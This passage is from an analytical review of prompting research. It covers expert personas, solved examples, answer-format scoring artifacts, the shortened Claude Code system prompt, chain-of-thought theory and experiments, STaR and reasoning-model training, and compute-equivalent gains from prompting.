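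Llama 3.1 70B improved on 10 of the 27 tasks and got worse on none when the roles had the middle level of detail. The largest Gemma 2 model improved on 3 tasks and got worse on 6 with the most detailed roles. These counts are well above what chance would produce, so some gains seem to be real, but they are specific to a model and users of other models can't rely on them.

Irrelevant details did more harm. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned models a name or favorite color, accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. Their measure exaggerates how often such details hurt, because it takes the worst result in each group of names or colors. But that can't explain a drop of almost 30 points, because every task had at least 200 questions, too many for chance to produce a drop that large.

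It is unclear whether personas ever improved accuracy. Meincke told the magazine that people assumed personas would help when language models first came out, but that it "matters less today". Later training may have given models the same benefit without a persona, but the early evidence is too weak to show that there was much benefit. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and 15 of them tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which one. Some did not compare results with and without a persona.

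Roles do change how an answer reads. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. The roles consistently gave answers more depth of expertise but made them less clear, and they worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. Averaging several measures of quality hid this trade-off. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites a related finding that expert personas helped with tasks that depend on a model's alignment training but hurt factual recall.

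The companies' advice to assign roles is reasonable for setting a tone or an audience, and Meincke also considers personas "immensely useful" for shaping responses. But Vaugrante and colleagues note that developers' documentation also recommends roles for accuracy, and the tests provide little evidence that roles improve it.

### Solved examples and the format of answers

Solved examples are harder to dismiss, since they produced the main result of the GPT-3 paper. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether examples with written-out reasoning still help on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box.

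On GSM8K, examples in the prompt appeared to help because of how replies were scored. The usual scoring programs take the last number in a reply as the answer, which is often wrong when the answer is in a box. Models that saw examples copied their format and ended with a phrase such as "So the answer is", which these programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring rule to read the number in the box, the prompt without examples did better than all the others.

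They also replaced the contents of the examples with "xxx". Examples that kept only the final phrase still raised the score under the old scoring rule. The gain, which was a scoring error for these models, disappeared when that phrase was removed too.

Even with the corrected rule, examples still significantly improved two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, and one newer but very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Examples rarely helped the stronger Qwen2.5 models and sometimes hurt them, even when Cheng and colleagues took the solutions in the examples from a more advanced model. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen2.5 model.

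The study applied one scoring rule to older and newer models, which makes it better evidence of absorption than most replications. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models learned the necessary patterns of reasoning in training. But GSM8K and MATH are famous benchmarks, and developers have trained recent models on a lot of similar material, so examples might still help on an unfamiliar type of problem.

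A retest of programming techniques had the same problem with formats. In *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (2024), GPT-4o translated functions from Python to Java. It scored 0% without an example and 78% with one. Without the example, it had been writing a complete Java class where the test expected a single function. The gain is useful to anyone whose software has to read the output, but it doesn't show that the example made GPT-4o better at translating code.

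The same study tested prompting techniques by having GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, write one-sentence descriptions of code. A language model rated each description from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, Java | o1-mini, Java | GPT-4o, Python | o1-mini, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 4.14 | 4.23 | 3.71 | 4.12 |
| Solved examples | 4.19 | 4.15 | 3.89 | 4.00 |
| Chain of thought | 4.26 | 3.98 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
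| Expert role | 4.44 | 3.98 | 4.26 | 4.04 |
| Asking the model to correct its own answer | 4.42 | 3.76 | 4.46 | 3.71 |

Every technique raised GPT-4o's ratings and lowered o1-mini's. The two models came out within months of each other, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. It could come from o1-mini's training to reason or from its smaller size, and the study can't separate the two. The judge may also prefer the kind of description that the techniques produce in GPT-4o. Still, a developer who reused these GPT-4o prompts with o1-mini would have lowered its ratings.

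### Do techniques age?

In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig directly compared older models with newer ones, pairing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, Qwen2 7B with Qwen2.5 7B, and Mistral 7B with Mistral Large. The 218 tasks were to write Python functions taken from open-source projects. Five prompts per task, six models and three runs produced 19,620 answers. They then dropped 23 tasks where they couldn't extract code from every answer.

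The "solved examples" in this study are two input-output pairs for the function the model has to write. The contrastive version of chain of thought adds explained examples, some deliberately wrong. The table gives the average number of functions solved out of 195 with no technique, and the change with each technique.

| Model | No technique | Solved examples | Chain of thought | Contrastive chain of thought |
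|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that gains from prompting techniques shrink in newer GPT models but persist in Qwen. The table supports this only loosely. In the GPT models, the gain from solved examples shrank, but the gain from contrastive chain of thought did not. Ordinary chain of thought didn't help even the older GPT model, so there was no gain to shrink. The older Qwen model did worse with all three techniques and the newer one did better with two, so the newer model's gains can't have persisted from the older one.

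Most of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance, and Rudyk and colleagues report no significance tests. With 195 tasks, a simple comparison of two prompts has a margin of error of about ±19 functions. Testing both prompts on the same functions narrows that margin, but all but the largest change in the table would fall within even half of it. The Mistral comparison also mixes model size with age, because Mistral Large has 123 billion weights and Mistral 7B has about 7 billion.

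The study's result for GPT-4o is more surprising. The study took its tasks and some of its prompts from an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, which also tested GPT-4o, so the scores should have been about the same. These are the percentages of functions solved on the same 195 tasks.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Khojah and colleagues | Rudyk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No technique | 47.7 | 42.3 |
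| Solved examples | 51.6 | 43.6 |
| Chain of thought | 47.2 | 41.0 |

The drop of 5 to 8 points between the studies is larger than the effect of any technique in either one. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that their scores were lower overall partly because the studies used different Mistral models, but that can't explain a drop in GPT-4o's scores. OpenAI may have updated the model, or the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have lowered its scores. A researcher who compared a new technique in one study with a baseline from the other could therefore find a gain or loss that the technique didn't cause. In both studies, chain of thought didn't help GPT-4o on these tasks.

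GPT-4o solved only one more function than GPT-3.5 when neither had any help, although it is much better at programming in general. This is probably because functions in real projects often depend on code elsewhere in the project, which the prompts left out. Even a more capable model can't reliably infer that code. Khojah and colleagues found that input-output examples and the function's signature, which lists the arguments it takes, improved results most clearly. Both give the model information about the task that it doesn't otherwise have and couldn't have learned in training if it never saw the project.

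*Much Ado about Prompting* supports a similar view from a different task, classifying text messages from experiments. Larger models made better use of additional information and were less sensitive to its wording and format, but small models could do worse when given it. The paper advises researchers to worry less about prompting techniques and to write the instructions they would give to human annotators, with context, definitions and examples.

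The models in Rudyk and colleagues' study, Vaugrante and colleagues' preprint, and *Principled Personas* all date from 2024 or earlier, so they are several generations old by December 2026. The results can show that a technique failed to generalize in 2024, but only tests on newer models can show whether techniques have kept losing value since then.

### The shorter system prompt in Claude Code

The most prominent recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt in July 2026 for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's post about the change, explains that many of the old rules were there to prevent the worst mistakes, such as deleting files. Anthropic knew that some rules were wrong for some requests but kept them because older models made too many errors without them. By the time it cut the prompt,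 the rules had also begun to conflict. In a single request, a model might get instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments.

In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says that early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions. Prompts then grew longer as models became better at understanding them, and now they are getting shorter again. If that is right, prompt length is a poor measure of how much prompting matters, since better models led first to longer prompts and then to shorter ones.

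Anthropic moved some of the removed guidance elsewhere. Instructions for code review and for checking work went into skills that load on demand, and instructions for using tools went into the tools' descriptions. The model can therefore still read a good part of the old text, just not in every request. The 80% figure measures how much one document shrank, and the total amount of instruction the model receives during a typical task may have fallen by much less.

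Anthropic reported no measurable loss but gave no scores, and its coding evaluations may not measure the behavior the deleted rules were meant to control. A rule against deleting files matters in perhaps one session in thousands, so removing it could leave a benchmark score unchanged even if the rule was still useful. A rule about comments affects how code reads, which tests of whether the code runs would not detect.

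Shihipar's account favors the third explanation, that models now learn in training what the rules used to supply. But the published result would look the same if some of the rules had never helped. Testing the old prompt and the new, shorter one on both an old and a new model would distinguish these cases. If the shorter prompt hurts the old model but not the new one, training has replaced the rules. If it hurts neither, the rules were never needed, at least for anything the evaluation measures. Anthropic has older Claude models and its own evaluations, so it could run this comparison more easily than any outside researcher.

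## Chain of thought, from prompt to training method

Chain of thought is the best-documented case of a prompting technique that later became part of model training, and the strongest candidate for a general finding from prompting research. It became famous as a prompting technique in 2022, although other researchers had already trained models to write out their working.

### Eight worked examples and one phrase

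In an ordinary few-shot prompt, each example is a question followed by its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning steps that lead from the question to the answer. They wrote eight such examples by hand, without tuning them, and used the same eight on four of their five sets of math problems. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as percentages of correct answers.

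| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest PaLM model's score more than tripled, slightly exceeding the previous best of 55%, which came from a GPT-3 model trained for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. Small models did worse with written steps because they produced fluent but illogical reasoning. The gain was also larger on harder problems. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without written steps, while on a set that needed several steps its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

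Wei and colleagues checked whether the gain depended on who wrote the examples. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% with worked examples by three different people, and about 12.6% with examples written by crowd workers. All of these are well above the 6.5% it scored without worked steps.

Wording still mattered on some tasks. When the model had to say whether a coin was heads up after a series of flips, it was right 99.6% of the time with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's, where guessing would give 50%. For reversing a list of five items, two authors couldn't write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

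Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and used only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The model first writes out its reasoning after the phrase, and a second prompt then adds that reasoning and a request for the final answer. On GSM8K, the phrase raised the score of the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 10.4% to 40.7%, and that of the largest PaLM model from 12.5% to 43.0%.

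They also compared 16 phrases on the set of word problems where the model scored 17.7% without one. The nine phrases that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. The seven that didn't, such as "Abrakadabra!" and "Don't think. Just feel.", scored between 9.3% and 18.8%. The famous phrase scored highest, so prompt selection may have slightly inflated its exact score, but it can't explain the 27-point gap between the worst phrase that encouraged reasoning and the best one that didn't.

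Some of the other gains in the paper come from how the researchers asked for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model's baseline score was 12.7% with one wording of that request and 54.3% with another. With the phrase added, the scores were 54.8% and 52.3%, a gain of 42 points or a loss of 2. A score of 12.7% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, which suggests that the model often gave no readable answer. On the coin problems, the phrase raised the scores by 79 and 34 points, so it clearly helped there.

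### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. This limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence, with each depending on the one before. Writing a token raises the limit, because the token is fed back into the bottom layer and can carry an intermediate result. A model with 60 layers that writes 100 tokens can perform up to about 6,000 steps in sequence instead of 60. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

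Suppose a ball is hidden under cup 2 of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. The ball moves to cup 5, stays there during the second swap, and ends under cup 4. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap needs only the last position and the next swap to continue, however long the sequence gets, whereas a model that has to answer at once must combine all the swaps within its fixed number of layers.

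Complexity theory makes this precise with two classes of problems. TC⁰ is a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, whatever the length of the input. NC¹ is a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹. With three or four cups, it would be too easy for the theorems below to apply. The proofs assume that the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally believe.

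Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, with numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. They proved two things:

- No transformer of fixed depth can answer either task directly at every input length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial of that length.
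- A transformer of constant size can write out a correct solution at any length. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations.

They also trained small transformers on these tasks and on two textbook algorithm problems. The models mostly stayed below 60% accuracy when trained to answer directly, but when trained on written steps they learned to solve the problems, including some longer than any in training.

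Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute on an input of length n.

| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Not the five-cup problem |
| About log n | At most slightly more | No known problem where this helps |
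| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | The five-cup problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Large systems of linear equations |

The positive results use slightly idealized transformers, which scale the numbers between layers differently from standard ones. According to a more recent overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, while transformers with unlimited chain-of-thought steps can simulate any computer program.

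These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that a prompt can bring out the right steps. They also describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For 1,000 swaps, a model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in only 10 rounds. A model with 60 layers may have enough layers to do that, so the theorems don't prove that it needs to write out intermediate steps for problems of ordinary size.

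Experiments have to show whether the explanation applies to real models, and Wei and colleagues ran three useful ones. Each replaced the worked examples with something that shares one of their features. LaMDA's scores on GSM8K were:

| Examples in the prompt | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 |
| The equation, then the answer | 5.4 |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 6.1 |
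| The reasoning, then the answer | 14.3 |

They concluded from the dots that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. A narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. The dots gave the model more tokens to process, but a dot looks the same whatever the model has calculated, so it can't carry a result from one step to the next. If the layer argument is right, dots should therefore help much less than words. Nobody had trained these models to use dots, either, and Holtzman and Tan point to later work in which models did use extra computation without reasoning in words.

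Putting the reasoning after the answer removed the gain, so the examples weren't simply helping the model access relevant knowledge. Writing only the equation didn't help on GSM8K, but it did help on problems with one or two steps, where the equation is easy to read off the question.

The content of the examples matters less in some cases. When Kojima and colleagues put worked common-sense examples in front of multiple-choice algebra problems, the score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% for algebra examples. On word problems that required a number instead of a letter, common-sense examples gave only 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for matching examples. Examples seem to work partly by showing the model that it should reason and how to present the answer, as Min and colleagues found for ordinary few-shot prompts.

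Serial computation probably explains only part of why chain of thought helps. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) calls the precise mechanisms "poorly understood" and reports that seemingly trivial steps can sharply raise a model's chance of success. In the same study, giving a weaker model as little as the first 20% of another model's reasoning significantly improved its performance on problems it had failed. That is easier to explain if the opening contains a useful idea than if it only adds computation.

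### Mostly for math and logic

If written steps help by carrying intermediate results, they should help most on problems where many steps depend on earlier ones. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 with a total of 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following a list of operations), 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without it.

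Published papers may favor techniques that worked, so Sprague and colleagues also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Chain of thought raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but made little or no difference on common sense, reading comprehension and language understanding. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

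One exception was StrategyQA, a benchmark of questions designed to need several steps, on which 10 of the 14 models improved consistently with chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues also note that chain of thought uses more computation than a direct answer, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount.

To find out why chain of thought improves results, researchers had models write a Python program as a plan for solving each problem. The model then either answered straight from the plan, worked through it step by step, or handed it to a Python interpreter. On most tasks, the plan alone accounted for only part of the gain. Models did better when they worked through the plan, and usually did best with the interpreter. So the written steps mainly help a model carry out a calculation and keep track of the results, which ordinary software does more reliably.

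A tool can't correct a model's misunderstanding of a problem, though. When Wei and colleagues used a calculator to correct the arithmetic in GPT-3's written steps, the model's GSM8K score rose only from 46.9% to 49.6%. In a sample of 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, 54% had major errors of understanding or coherence.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, registered predictions based on serial depth before collecting most of the data, then tested three open models from 2024. The direct condition limited each answer to 32 tokens (64 on MATH and 256 on the HumanEval programming problems), which left little or no room for reasoning. Each cell shows percent accuracy, first without written steps and then with them.

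| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder math) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

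As predicted, reasoning produced large gains in math for all three models. It made almost no difference on the simpler tests, although the prediction was that it might hurt. Within benchmarks, accuracy without written steps fell as problems needed more steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed about level. The programming results are harder to trust because, without reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 32-billion-parameter one by 12 points, which suggests that answer formats or scoring affected the results.

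The study also supports the theory less strongly than its terms imply. Kurtulush assigns whole benchmarks to complexity classes, but those classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get longer, and GSM8K problems need only two to eight steps. When another model classified the individual questions, it often disagreed with the assigned types. Kurtulush acknowledges that the formal bound that inspired the study would apply only to prompts of more than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. The results therefore don't test the theorem, but they are good evidence for a practical limit on calculation without written steps.

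Wei and colleagues concluded in 2022 that chain of thought helps only models with around 100 billion weights, although it had tripled the score of their own 62-billion-weight PaLM model. Two years later, models with 7 or 8 billion weights gained about 60 points or more from it, which shows that the threshold depended on how developers trained models in 2022.

These gains measure the effect of written reasoning, which is no longer the same as the effect of asking for it. Vaugrante and colleagues found no average gain from "Let's think step by step" in models that mostly reasoned without the phrase. Kurtulush compared reasoning with almost no reasoning and found huge gains. The two results are compatible, and they show that a prompt can become useless even though the process it used to trigger is still important.

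### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers trained models to write out steps before the well-known chain-of-thought prompts appeared. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) described a "scratchpad", text in which a model writes intermediate results before its answer. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad shows each column of the sum and the digit carried over. They trained models on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits. All but the smallest models learned the task with scratchpads and also solved some nine- and ten-digit sums. Models trained without scratchpads solved none of the longer sums.

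The same paper tried scratchpads as a prompting technique, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. These are the scores in percent.

| Task | Prompt, answer only | Prompt, scratchpad | Training, answer only | Training, scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the value of a polynomial | 8.8 | 20.1 | 31.8 | 50.7 |
| Predicting the output of a short program | 11 | 26.5 | 20 | 41.5 |

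Scratchpads helped in every case, and scores were higher after training. For the polynomials, this was true even though the trained model had 8 billion weights and the prompted one had 137 billion. The prompted score of 26.5% also depended on a scoring rule that Nye and colleagues relaxed after seeing that the model put its result under the wrong variable name. Under the original rule, the score was about zero. With only 374 real programming tasks to learn from, however, the trained scratchpad model predicted 5% of outputs correctly, against 10% for the model that answered directly.

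Scratchpad training needs worked solutions, which are expensive to write. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used prompting to produce them. Their method needs a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples, and it runs as a loop:

1. Put the worked examples in a prompt and have the model write reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the reasoning that led to a correct answer.
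3. For each question the model got wrong, reveal the correct answer as a hint, ask for reasoning again, and keep it if it reaches that answer.
4. Train the original model on everything kept, leaving out the hints, and repeat the loop with the improved model.

They applied this to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. It scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, which was 35.9 points higher than with a few-shot prompt and 12.5 points higher than with training on the answers alone. A trained model 30 times as large scored 73.0%. On two-digit sums, GPT-J started below 1% even with worked examples in the prompt. After 16 rounds, it reached 89.5% on sums of one to five digits.

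The result on CommonsenseQA suggests that training on selected reasoning may help on tasks where prompting for reasoning doesn't. Sprague and colleagues later found that prompted chain of thought barely helps on such questions. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the filter checks only the answer, so it can keep bad reasoning that happened to reach the correct answer.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, training moves the weights in the direction

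average of R × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question)

The symbol ∇ stands for the change in weights that would most increase the logarithm of the probability. Wrong attempts have R = 0, so they don't affect the update, just as STaR discards them. If a program can check the answer, nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like.

OpenAI trained o1, which it announced in September 2024, with large-scale reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the training teaches the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought". OpenAI reported that o1 would rank among the top 500 US students in a qualifier for the national math olympiad and that it was more accurate than people with PhDs on a science benchmark. The announcement doesn't describe the training in enough detail for outsiders to tell which earlier ideas OpenAI used.

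The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed more about its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting from a model without post-training. R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, according to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek used simple rules to reward it for correct answers, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code, and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. During training, R1-Zero began to check and reconsider its own work.

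The training still used a prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reproduces the template, which describes a conversation where the assistant first thinks through the user's problem and then answers, and specifies the markers that should enclose each part. Like the shorter prompt "Let's think step by step", it calls for reasoning without specifying how to reason, so the self-checking came from training and not from an instruction.

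R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore began training the full R1 on selected examples of long, clear reasoning, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on examples. One later stage used about 800,000 examples, most of which the model had generated and DeepSeek had filtered.

### What became of elaborate prompts

Microsoft's Medprompt shows how far prompting alone had advanced by late 2023. For each medical question, it looked up similar solved questions and added chains of thought that GPT-4 had written for them. It then ran the prompt several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and chose the most common answer. *From Medprompt to o1* reports that o1-preview outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, even without any of these techniques.

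Since Medprompt already included chain of thought, the comparison suggests that trained reasoning can outperform prompted reasoning even when the latter is combined with other techniques. However, o1-preview may have differed from GPT-4 in more than its reasoning training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. Prompts also still had some influence on o1-preview. It reasoned for longer when one prompt in the study asked it to take its time and said the user would be very sad if it answered quickly.

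*Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports a rare test of step-by-step prompting on a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, with its built-in reasoning turned off. The model scored 39.4% on problems from HMMT, a difficult high-school math competition, and 60.6% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step in its reply. The old instruction can still have a large effect when the built-in reasoning that replaced it is turned off. But the scores are consistent with 13 and 20 correct answers out of 33, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

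The 39.4% also shows how much a recent model can do without its built-in reasoning. Smaller models have improved at this too. Qwen 2.5 32B got 39.9% on GSM8K when allowed to write very little, nearly the same as the 40.7% that a GPT-3 model more than five times its size had reached with "Let's think step by step". Some of this improvement may come from memorization, because GSM8K problems have circulated widely since 2021. But if models can do more per token, which problems need written steps will keep changing, and any list of tasks on which chain of thought helps will go out of date.

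### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI also turned prompting into a training method, but for behavior instead of math. It trains a model on its own revised answers. Holtzman and Tan treat it as a main example of prompting's influence because people supervise the process through principles written in plain language. They add that it contradicted a common belief that training a model on its own output can only make it worse.

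Prompting deserves more credit in Constitutional AI than in STaR. STaR's worked examples only start the loop, and an answer key determines what the model learns from. Constitutional AI has no answer key for whether a reply is harmful or fair, so the text of the principles determines what counts as an improvement. Developers who changed the principles would expect a different model. Training is still needed to make the behavior last when the principles are no longer in the prompt.

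### How much credit prompting deserves

Holtzman and Tan count reasoning models as a product of prompting. They argue that developers would have struggled to develop them without the earlier experiments with prompts.

The order of events is less favorable to prompting than this suggests, since Wei and colleagues themselves cite work from 2017 that trained models to write out steps in words. The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K found that a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when trained on written solutions and 5.2% when trained on answers alone, according to Kurtulush. Scratchpads followed in the same year. Also in 2021, Reynolds and McDonell proposed prompting models with a phrase about splitting a problem into steps, but Kojima and colleagues note that the pair didn't measure its effect across different tasks.

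Written steps were already known to help before the prompting papers of 2022. Those papers showed that large models could produce useful steps on many tasks without being trained to do so, given only eight examples or one sentence. This finding was new and important, and it directly influenced later training. Zelikman and colleagues took the questions for their CommonsenseQA prompt from Wei and colleagues, and the format of their arithmetic problems from Nye and colleagues.

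A prompt can also make reinforcement learning possible even when it contributes little to the final score, because reinforcement learning can reward only successes that occur. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success. If a prompt raises the success rate to one in 10, that chance rises to 81%.

The later gains came mostly from training. R1-Zero's template contained the same instruction to reason throughout training, so the instruction can't explain why the model's reasoning improved. For o1, the best evidence is the Medprompt comparison, in which GPT-4 scored well below o1 even with prompted chain of thought and several other techniques. Prompting also wasn't the only possible starting point, since DeepSeek began training the full R1 on worked examples, much as Nye and colleagues had done with scratchpads.

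Holtzman and Tan are right that a prompting result changed how developers train models, and few other techniques have done this. But prompting does not deserve credit for everything reasoning models learned through later training.

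## The value of prompting measured in training compute

Prompting with written steps raised the largest PaLM model's score on grade-school math by 39 points, and a single solved example raised GPT-3's score on two-digit sums by almost 23. These numbers don't show how prompting compares with better training, because a point can be harder to gain on one test than on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed using the extra training compute that would have raised the score as much as a common unit for such gains. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

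They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a similar model would need to reach that second score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 on a test means the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have. Ideally, all the models would belong to one family, and each would have the best balance of size and training text for its compute.

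Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their scores from published papers. Those papers rarely include a model trained with exactly C′, so the third step usually gives only a lower bound. If a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, C′ must be greater than the larger model's compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens, so when two models were trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their compute is the ratio of their sizes.

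### Solved examples in GPT-3

OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so training compute was roughly proportional to the number of weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, the version with 6.7 billion weights scored higher with solved examples in its prompt than the 175-billion version did without them. Adding examples was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 26 (175 ÷ 6.7). On two other tests, of everyday physics and reading comprehension, the 6.7-billion version with examples beat only one of the larger versions without them, the 13-billion one, which gives a factor of about 2.

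The SuperGLUE figure is partly due to a weak baseline. In one of the eight tasks, the model must say whether a word is used in the same way in two sentences, so guessing would score about 50%. *UL2* (2022), a paper on a later Google model, lists the full GPT-3 as scoring 0.0% on this task without examples and averaging 61.2% over all eight. Guessing on this task would have raised the average to 67.5%. As with Kojima and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, a score this far below chance suggests that the replies weren't readable as answers, so part of the gain came from showing GPT-3 the expected answer format.

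The gain also varies with the test and the number of examples, as two more results from Brown and colleagues show (in percent).

| Test | 6.7 billion, no examples | 6.7 billion, one example | 6.7 billion, 15 or 20 examples | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 70.3 | 65.4 | 79.1 | 76.2 |
| HellaSwag (most sensible continuation) | 67.4 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 78.9 |

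On LAMBADA, 15 examples again give a gain above 26. With one example, the same model scored below the 67.1% that the 2.7-billion-parameter version reached with none. The gain is therefore under 0.4, meaning the example lowered the score as much as removing more than half of the training compute would. On HellaSwag, 20 examples made no difference.

### Written steps in PaLM

For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues used the scores that Wei and colleagues published for PaLM. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so the ratio of sizes again gives the ratio of compute. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model with written steps beat the 540-billion-parameter model without them, which took about 9 times as much compute to train (540 ÷ 62). The table compares the two models on all five sets of math problems.

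| Test | 62 billion, no steps | 62 billion, written steps | 540 billion, no steps | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | at least 9 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | at least 9 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | about 1.7 |
| SVAMP | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | about 0.9 |
| AQuA | 25.6 | 22.4 | 25.2 | no meaningful value |

Davidson and colleagues give the first two gains. The next two follow from the same scores, assuming accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Their summary table lists a gain above 9 for chain of thought "on many benchmarks", but it made the 62-billion-parameter model worse on two of these five benchmarks.

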